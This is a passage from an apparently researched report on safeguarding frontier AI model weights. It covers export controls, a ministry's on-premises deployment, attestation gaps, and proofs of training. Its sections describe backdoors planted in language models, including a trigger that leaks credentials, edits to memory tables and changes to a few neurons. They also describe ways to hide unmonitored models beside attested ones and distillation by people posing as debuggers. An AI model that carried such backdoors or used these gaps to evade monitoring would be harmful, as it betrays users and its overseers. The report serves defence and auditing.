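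On 26 June the Commerce Department exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. On 30 June it wrote that a licence was "no longer required" for either family of models (Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026)), ending restrictions that had lasted 18 days.

The legal basis was shaky. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Commerce treated remote access to a model as an export, although its own advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 had taken the opposite view of cloud software. One of Anthropic's customers sued. But a developer that receives such a letter has to respond the same day, long before a court decides whether the letter was lawful. Anyone sending weights abroad should therefore plan for the possibility that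 a letter arrives after the recipient already has the copy.

### A ministry asks for the terabyte

Suppose a Brazilian ministry wants the example model in its own data centre, to work with tax and health records. It says the records must stay in Brazil and no foreign government should be able to switch the service off. The second reason is hard to dismiss after June 2026.

**Could the developer accept a leak?** The developer has to assume that the ministry, or a spy inside it, could eventually get a readable copy, so it tests the model with the safeguards removed. If the model gave serious help with biological weapons or major cyberattacks, the developer should refuse to provide a copy and offer to run the model for the ministry at a site the developer controls. Suppose that in this case the tests find little dangerous help beyond what the best open-weight models already offer. Refusing would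 then protect the developer's revenue more than the public, because the ministry could download one of those models.

A smaller step, such as using a data centre in Brazil owned by a US cloud company, would keep the records in the country. It wouldn't meet the second need, because a US company has to obey a US order. Only a copy on the ministry's own machine would come close to meeting that need.

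**Is it legal?** The weights no longer need a licence, though the developer's lawyers still have to check the ministry and its intended uses. The 2025 rule would have required one because Brazil wasn't on its list of friendly countries. Unless the ministry already owns a suitable machine, it may wait longer for the hardware than for the model. The example model's weights fit on one machine with eight B200 GPUs, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) lists Brazil among five countries for which the November rule added licence requirements for advanced chips. The rule exempts qualifying recipients with US headquarters, but the ministry isn't one.

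**How long may the model run without contact?** The developer wants to be able to withdraw a faulty version, and the ministry wants to keep running the model if it is cut off. If the machine renews its authorization halfway through each period, the period must be at least 36 days to outlast another 18-day suspension. The two sides settle on 60 days. This guarantees the ministry at least 30 days of use after a cut-off, and the developer accepts that a withdrawn version may run for up to 60.

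Neither side gets everything it wanted. A three-month suspension would still stop the service, and even a renewal might need a licence under the reasoning in Commerce's June letter, so the ministry should keep an open-weight model ready as a fallback.

The developer approves the request on these terms:

| Condition | Who or what enforces it | What could still go wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One encrypted copy, with its own model key and outer key | The developer's key broker | A leak of this copy still exposes the whole model |
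| The key goes only to one listed machine | The broker, using attestation | The ministry opens the machine |
| Authorization lasts 60 days | The approved software | Someone runs a stolen plaintext copy |
| Fine-tuned versions stay under the same conditions | The broker and the approved software | Someone fine-tunes a stolen copy elsewhere |
| Inspectors may visit at short notice | Contract | Tampering between visits |
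| The ministry reports any break-in within a day | Contract | The ministry doesn't notice, or keeps quiet |
| Everything ends after three years | The developer destroys its keys; the ministry promises to delete the rest | A hidden plaintext copy |

The approval covers this version only. If the ministry asks for the next model, the developer starts again by testing that model with its safeguards removed, because a good record over three years doesn't change what someone malicious could do with the new model.

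## What the checks leave unproven

Suppose the Brazilian ministry switches on its server and every check passes. The developer's signature is valid, the attestation report matches the expected values, the broker releases the key, and every block agrees with the root hash. Unless somebody has stolen an attestation key, the developer now knows that an approved program has loaded the approved weights on a listed machine. But the checks cover only that copy on that machine, and much of what could go wrong with a model is outside their scope.

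### Whether another copy exists

The register lists only the copies that somebody recorded. If an engineer copied a checkpoint to a test disk and told nobody, a search of the register won't find it. Signatures and attestation won't reveal it either, because they apply only to the file or machine being checked.

Even hardware that passes attestation can run a second model. Gloria Z points out that the operator can start another virtual machine beside the attested one and run a different model on it without monitoring, and neither machine can detect the other. In a data centre with 10,000 GPUs, she calculates, a hidden 1% could perform 10<sup>24</sup> operations in about 100 days, enough to reach the strict training limit in one proposed treaty. Running a stolen model takes far less computing power. In the example service, which has 1,300 GPUs, a hidden 1% would be 13 GPUs, just enough for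 one extra copy of the example model.

Auditors could look for hidden work by metering electricity and network traffic. They could also have a GPU run a short, timed calculation on weights it is supposed to hold, since a GPU that has to fetch them from elsewhere will finish too late. A result that arrives on time shows that the approved model is in memory, but it doesn't rule out a second model unless the approved data fills nearly all the memory. No such test can detect a copy on a disconnected drive.

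The best way to address the possibility of a stolen copy is to put an upper bound on how much data could have left. If outbound traffic is capped at 1 Mbit/s, at most 324 GB can leave the network in 30 days, so the 500 GB compressed model can't have left that way within a month of its creation. After 46 days the cap alone no longer rules this out, and the developer has to rely on its traffic records. If the metered total since the file was created is only 50 GB, no complete copy went out over the network. Somebody may still have carried out a drive, or sent out a model key for an encrypted copy stolen earlier. The developer can therefore support the claim that no complete copy left over the network, which is weaker than the claim that no other copy exists.

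### Whether the approved software is safe

A measurement identifies the program that started but doesn't show everything the program can do. Suppose the example model's loading program, with measurement 5a18, still has a function that engineers once used to send the loaded weights to another server. Every machine running 5a18 passes attestation, even though the function still works. As Gloria Z explains, software that sends data to an unprotected server destroys the data's confidentiality without breaking the hardware's encryption.

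The measurement may also omit the setting that turns such a function on. Gloria Z reports that the security firm Trail of Bits emphasized gaps of this kind in its audit of WhatsApp's private AI service. Environment variables, feature flags and start-up options can change what a program does. If the export option comes from an unmeasured file, a server that is sending out the weights produces the same report as one that isn't. An intruder who breaks into the kernel after start-up can replace parts of the software without changing the original measurements.

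A developer can reduce these risks by removing whatever the server doesn't need, such as remote login, the command line and the tools for installing software. It can also record each release in a public log, so that an insider can't secretly give one site a different version. Somebody still has to read the code and trace every way data can leave. This is hard when the serving software is large and changes often, and outsiders usually can't do it because laboratories keep much of that software secret.

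An egress limit outside the server is probably more useful than another round of code review, because it slows theft of the weights even if reviewers missed a function that exports them. It doesn't protect the 32-byte decryption key, which is small enough to leave despite the limit. The program that handles the key should therefore be much smaller than the one that runs the model, and reviewers should spend most of their time on it.

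### How the model behaves

A **backdoor** is a hidden behaviour that only a particular trigger activates. The load check catches a backdoor that an insider plants after the developer signs the weights. If the insider plants it earlier, the signature covers it too, and the weights pass every later check with the backdoor intact.

Researchers demonstrated several backdoors in 2026. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* describes one that the security company ProjectDiscovery built into Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Alibaba, using only a public dataset and a rented GPU. When the altered model ran inside a coding tool and the trigger appeared, it leaked the project's credentials.

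In a controlled experiment, Pillar Security and Fujitsu Research of Europe put a backdoor in a newer component, a set of memory tables that some models read while they run, by changing about 0.02% of the model's parameters. *BadEngram* (2026) reports that the backdoor worked on 96.6% of inputs with the trigger and went off by mistake on 0.1% of similar inputs without it. The main weights were unchanged, so a load check that covers only those weights would have passed. The manifest therefore has to include every table the model reads.

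Microsoft's result is the most relevant to custody. Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026) reports that changing fewer than ten of a model's neurons was enough to plant a backdoor, without retraining. The attacker needs write access to the weights, which a hacked account or storage system could provide. Microsoft said it hadn't seen anyone use the technique in a real attack.

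Ordinary testing is unlikely to find a well-chosen trigger. If the trigger is one sequence of four tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, there are 10<sup>20</sup> possible sequences. A billion tests of 1,000 random tokens each would have about a 1 in 100 million chance of including the right one. Real triggers may be easier to guess, but in one of Microsoft's examples the trigger was a change of date, which a tester would have to think of trying.

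*Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments* (Scovetta, 2026) announced a joint paper in October in which Microsoft and NVIDIA advise companies to "establish provenance before behavior". Companies should first use signatures to confirm that they have the file the developer published, and then test it. If there is no signature, they should record the file's integrity as an open risk. The paper warns that no amount of testing establishes "what an artifact is". Checking provenance first is right, because test results are of little use if somebody can change the file afterwards, but a signature doesn't establish how the model behaves.

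There are two better ways to search for backdoors than guessing triggers. One is a scanner that Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) introduced in February, which doesn't require knowing the trigger. Models tend to memorize the examples that gave them a backdoor, so the scanner extracts memorized text, picks out suspicious phrases, and tests how the model responds to each. According to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Develops Scanner to Detect Backdoors in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026), the scanner works best on backdoors that always produce the same output, and it requires access to the model's files. A developer that keeps its weights private can therefore scan its own models, but its customers can't.

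A developer can also look for tampering by comparing the weights with an earlier version. Fine-tuning changes weights broadly, whereas Microsoft's implanted neurons show up as large changes in a few places. Microsoft found that AI agents could spot such edits, but needed the original weights to do so reliably. In the example register, the developer would compare the support model b204 with its parent 7c1e. This is a good reason to keep old checkpoints, although each one is another copy to guard.

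Comparing a model with its parent requires a clean parent, and it won't help much if the backdoor came from poisoned training data, because the change may look like normal training. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* (2026) describes Model Risk Bench, a test suite released on 1 December that measures weaknesses and the effect of fixes. It covers only the weaknesses that somebody knows to test for. A company that runs the model should therefore assume that the checks missed something. It should give the model few permissions, run model-written code in isolation, and have a person approve any action that could do serious damage.

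### Whether the lineage record is true

A signed lineage record shows who made a claim about a model's training, but not whether the claim is correct. A proof of training would show that it is correct by using a **zero-knowledge proof**, which lets one party prove it did a calculation correctly without revealing the secret data involved.

For fine-tuning, a cryptographic proof could replace much of the trust in the signer. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes a proof that fails if the trainer swaps in unapproved data, skips an update or changes the settings. A partner could then check that the support model came from 7c1e and the stated dataset. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) notes that such proofs in general protect the data and the model but reveal the training procedure, which is often a trade secret.

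Proving a full training run is much harder. An earlier estimate put the overhead at about 500,000 times the cost of training. In June 2026 Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, proposed a method that they expect to add only 2–10%. It also keeps the procedure private. It works like this:

1. Before training, the developer publishes a digest that commits it to a procedure, a dataset and a set of starting weights.
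2. The auditor picks random examples from the dataset. The developer trains on them for one step and proves that it followed the procedure.
3. During training, the GPUs compute Merkle roots of selected intermediate results, and the developer publishes these roots at every step.
4. Devices that the auditor trusts record digests of the traffic between machines, so that the developer can't invent the records of a run that never happened.
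5. The auditor picks random steps and random positions in the results. The developer reruns the calculation and proves that those values are correct and match the published roots.

The saving comes mainly from checking samples instead of the whole calculation. If 1% of the values in a table are wrong, a check of 4,605 random positions has a 10<sup>−20</sup> chance of missing them all. Sampling is weaker against small changes. Even if the auditor chose the right table and step, the same check finds a wrong value only about 60% of the time when 0.02% of the values are wrong, the same share as in the memory attack.

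The cost estimates assume a $100 million run for a model with 405 billion parameters.

| Cost to the developer | Estimate | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Making GPU arithmetic exactly repeatable | 1.6–8.2% | Tests of a 7-billion-parameter model on eight H100s |
| Computing Merkle roots | 0.5–1.5% | A planned improvement; the tested version added 1.6–3.3% |
| Storing the weights from the last 100 steps | Under 0.1% | 81 TB of storage |
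| Total | About 2–10% | |

These percentages are better read as a design goal than as a forecast. With the tested version of the Merkle calculation, the upper end is above 11%, without allowing for the move from eight GPUs to many thousands. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues also report that repeatable arithmetic slows one part of training, the backward pass of the attention layers, by 23–82%, and by more for longer texts. If the developer splits each layer across several GPUs, the existing repeatable settings reduce the bandwidth between them by 64–89%. The proposed remedy is new software for that case.

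The proof itself is the riskiest part. An earlier system proved one fine-tuning step for a 13-billion-parameter model in about 250 seconds, but it covered only a small adapter and used simplified arithmetic. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues say that nobody has demonstrated a zero-knowledge proof of backpropagation, the calculation that decides how to change each weight, for even a million parameters. If such a proof is infeasible, they would have to redesign the method. They list 13 open problems and hope for a deployable proof of concept in about 36 months, or mid-2029, but that date depends on several research teams succeeding in parallel. Sampling seems sound, and the jump from 500,000 times to a few percent is more plausible than it looks, because the old figure assumed a different kind of proof.

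The design covers only the first and largest phase of training. It doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning, training across several data centres, or mixture-of-experts models, which use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. All three are important for frontier models, so a proof for a current model would probably leave out much of the training that produced the version on sale.

It would also make custody harder. For the example model, the weights from the last 100 steps take up 200 TB and amount to 100 nearly identical copies, any of which a thief could use. The auditor's devices read the traffic between machines, which in this kind of training includes the weights, so a developer would need to guard those devices as closely as its own servers.

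Some evidence takes less computation to produce but proves less about the model. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes a proof that a particular checkpoint reaches a claimed score on inputs the auditor chose. The computation required doesn't grow with the length of the training run, but the score doesn't show which model the checkpoint was derived from.

Comparing models directly may reveal more about which model another was built from. *Models Don't Have Passports*, a Cisco study, compares the weights and behaviour of NVIDIA's Nemotron models, some of which NVIDIA built from Alibaba's Qwen weights and others from its own or Meta's. Cisco explains that because NVIDIA documents these origins, the researchers can check their results against them. The models built from Qwen should resemble Qwen more closely. A developer could use the same approach to investigate whether a suspicious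 new model was built from a stolen copy of its own. Similarity can support or contradict a lineage record, but it can't show which dataset somebody used.

### Whether someone is copying the model through its answers

A competitor can train its own model on another model's answers, a method called **distillation**. This produces an imitation without access to the original weights, though the competitor still has to pay for training. Every custody check can pass during distillation, because the server is doing exactly what the developer approved.

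Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) summarizes an Anthropic report on attempts to distill Claude. Some attackers pretended to be in a debugging session and asked for the model's reasoning word for word. Anthropic banned accounts, blocked some organizations' IP addresses, and had its models summarize their reasoning instead of showing it in full, which makes the text less useful for training.

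These measures work best against people who query the model themselves. Developers can also buy chat logs from other services whose customers used the model legitimately, which leaves no suspicious account to ban. The volumes are also easy to hide. The example service produces about 86 billion tokens a day, so a buyer collecting one ten-thousandth of them would have more than three billion after a year.

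*Beyond Attestation* (Das, 2026) proposes a control for information richer than ordinary answers, such as the probabilities the model gave to every possible token. With 100,000 possible tokens and two bytes per probability, the full list takes up 200 KB for every token of the answer, compared with about four bytes for the token itself.

Das considers a requester who has a genuine account and uses an attested machine but takes out more than they are entitled to. Attestation checks the machine when a session starts but doesn't approve each later release. In Das's proposed design, the model's output stays inside the protected environment until a separate check has approved its type, amount and destination. A counter records how much each requester has taken, and the hardware keeps the count where restoring an old copy of the virtual machine can't reset it. A requester who has reached a limit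 of 100 releases therefore can't get more by restoring a copy from when the count was 20. The check also has to cover every route out, including diagnostic tools and direct connections between GPUs.

One inventor's draft submission to the IETF describes an architecture that would suit outside evaluators who record a model's internal activity, since enough of those recordings could reveal its weights. The draft is due to expire on 10 March 2027 and doesn't specify a protocol or hardware. It states that the architecture wouldn't stop distillation from ordinary answers. A developer can only make that kind of copying slower and more expensive. If a model has abilities that nobody else should acquire, the developer has to limit who can use it at all.

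### Whether outsiders can confirm a laboratory's account

Most public information about OpenAI's and Anthropic's security comes from the companies themselves and from people who have seen their systems. Gloria Z divides checking an AI company's declarations into three tasks, which also apply to custody. An auditor would have to establish that the developer's records are accurate, compliant with its policy, and complete.

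The first two are feasible today. An auditor could request fresh attestation from every listed machine, compare the broker's log of key releases with the register, and rerun a sample of answers in a TEE to confirm which model produced them. The auditor should check every machine, because if two of the 200 machines in the example service ran something else, checking 20 at random would find at least one of them only 19% of the time.

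It is much harder to confirm that the list of 200 machines is complete, because the auditor gets it from the developer. The auditor could compare the list with the chip maker's sales records and the building's electricity use, and walk through the data centre to count the servers. These checks would make a large cluster hard to hide, but they would be much less likely to reveal one server in a rack rented under another company's name.

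The developer can at least make its records hard to change without detection by publishing the root hash of the whole register every month. The hash reveals nothing about the models or where they are. If the developer later deleted an entry, an auditor with access to the register would find that its hash no longer matched the published one. This method can't show that the developer failed to record something in the first place, so an employee who knows of a missing entry needs a safe way to report it.

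Attestation also requires outsiders to trust the chip makers, whose designs are mostly secret. An inspector could visit the factory, but then everyone else would have to trust the inspector. Gloria Z points to open chip designs such as OpenTitan and Caliptra as a partial answer, and suggests spreading the trust by requiring keys from several parties. A company's customers may accept trusting Nvidia, Intel or AMD, but a rival government is unlikely to, because all three are American.

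The table lists what each check proves when it passes.

| Check | What it proves | What it assumes | What would narrow the gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Register of copies | Where the recorded copies are | People and programs recorded every copy | Fewer copies, hardware egress limits, searches of old storage |
| Attestation | Which software started on which machine | The processor's keys are safe, the measurement covers every relevant setting, and the software is harmless | Smaller programs, measured settings, review of every exit |
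| Signature and load check | The server loaded the files the developer signed | The model was sound when the developer signed it | Comparison with the parent's weights, backdoor scans, few permissions |
| Lineage record | Who vouched for the model's history | The signer told the truth | Repeating the compression, proofs of fine-tuning, later proofs of training |
| Reruns of answers | The approved model produced the sampled answers | The verification server and the logs are honest | Limits on detailed outputs and on who may use the model, to slow distillation |
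| Outside audit | The records match the machines the auditor checked | The developer listed every machine and copy | Chip sales records, unannounced visits, published root hashes, protection for employees who report gaps |
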